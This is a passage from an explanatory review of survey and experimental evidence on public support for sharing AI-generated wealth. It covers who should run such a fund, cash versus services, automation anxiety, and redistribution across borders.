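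People may not have thought much about sharing AI wealth. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. Opinions on a subject people have rarely considered can change quickly when a campaign begins.

CSAIP's survey is the best evidence on how well support holds up against opposition. After people read the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents, and 48 led by at least 15 points (about 58% to 42%). But the arguments were very brief, and CSAIP acknowledges that some policies big enough to match the problem would face political difficulties. It says taxes and ownership plans are the least familiar ways to deal with AI's economic effects.

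### Who should run the fund

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the only survey here that asked who should run an AI wealth fund. An AI governance group ran the survey, recruiting 1,041 people online in 64 countries. Two thirds were under 35, so the results don't represent any country or the world as a whole.

The most common worry was corruption in distributing the money (48.7%), followed by government interference (32.2%). For a new global fund, 52% preferred a small team of experts, but for one that had grown to worldwide scale, 69% preferred a large representative council. 48% wanted the council's members picked for their expertise, 34% wanted them elected, and only 11% wanted governments to appoint them. Under the Sanders bill, the president would appoint every commissioner.

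The survey's results on cash also seem contradictory. When people imagined AI automating many jobs in their community, 57% wanted free public services and 10% wanted cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% wanted cash sent directly to people and 9% wanted government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want services but don't trust their governments to provide them. This is plausible because 56% distrusted their government to do what is right. But the questions also differed in scale, and people may have doubted that a global fund could run local hospitals and schools.

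*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a similar American survey about AI systems rather than money. In spring 2025, RAND, a policy research organisation, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a partnership of several countries or one between government and companies. Few people seem to want a single institution in charge of AI. The same may be true of a fund, but nobody has tested this.

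### Warnings about automation

If AI puts many people out of work, support for sharing its profits could rise. Kirkpatrick and Hmielowski found more support for basic income among people anxious about automation, and experiments can test whether the anxiety causes that support.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments with American workers for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019). Some workers read about automation's past and possible future effects on jobs. They became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade didn't change.

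This is a strong result for its time, because the lack of effect can't be due to people ignoring the information, but it may not hold now. In 2019 automation mostly meant industrial robots and self-checkout tills, and a worker could believe that it threatened other people's jobs without worrying about her own. In Verasight's June survey, 47% of adults were very concerned about AI leading to job loss, though only 19% felt a great deal of anxiety about employment and job security. Support for redistribution could still rise sharply once people lose their jobs, because reading a paragraph in a survey can't simulate that experience.

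### Sharing across borders

Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so most countries couldn't tax their profits or take their shares on the scale that Sanders proposes. For people everywhere to benefit, citizens of the companies' home countries will have to share with foreigners, which requires more solidarity than sharing with immigrants does.

The $350 billion that the Sanders fund might pay out would come to $1,023 for each American, or about $42 each if it were divided among the world's 8.3 billion people. If it were divided among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $440, which is 40% of a year's income for someone on $3 a day.

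Many people accept the principle of sharing AI's benefits widely. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 46% said the main reason to share them was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, compared with 32% who chose compensation for lost jobs and 13% who chose payment for personal data. The shared-knowledge argument applies across national borders. When asked which regions a fund should serve first, 64% chose the poorest, even if AI hadn't caused their poverty, and 55% preferred giving larger amounts to fewer people in need over spreading a limited budget thinly. But many respondents lived in countries that would gain from a global fund, so their answers don't show whether Americans would pay for one.

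For *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (2023), the economists Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch surveyed 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States about a worldwide limit on carbon emissions. Companies would buy permits to emit, and the money would fund a small basic income for every adult in the world. The researchers told respondents that the average person in their country would lose money, but about three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans still supported the policy.

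People might have said yes to look generous, so the researchers also ran a list experiment, in which people say only how many items on a list they support, not which ones. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their support. A separate survey of about 40,000 people in 20 countries found majorities for a tax on the very rich to help poor countries.

These results are stronger evidence of support than the AI polls, because people knew about the cost and still agreed. But no government was close to adopting the plan, so respondents had heard no campaign against it. In the United States, a small loss of support would remove the majority. The plan would also slow the rise in temperature, a benefit to everyone that an AI dividend wouldn't provide. Rich countries have never spent much on foreign aid. The United Nations set a target of 0.7% of national income in 1970, and the United States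 has never met it.

Lundgren and Tallberg's results also suggest that people in the countries with the largest AI companies are the least interested in international cooperation. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national regulation. The question was about regulation, not money, and people would presumably find it harder to accept sharing profits with foreigners.
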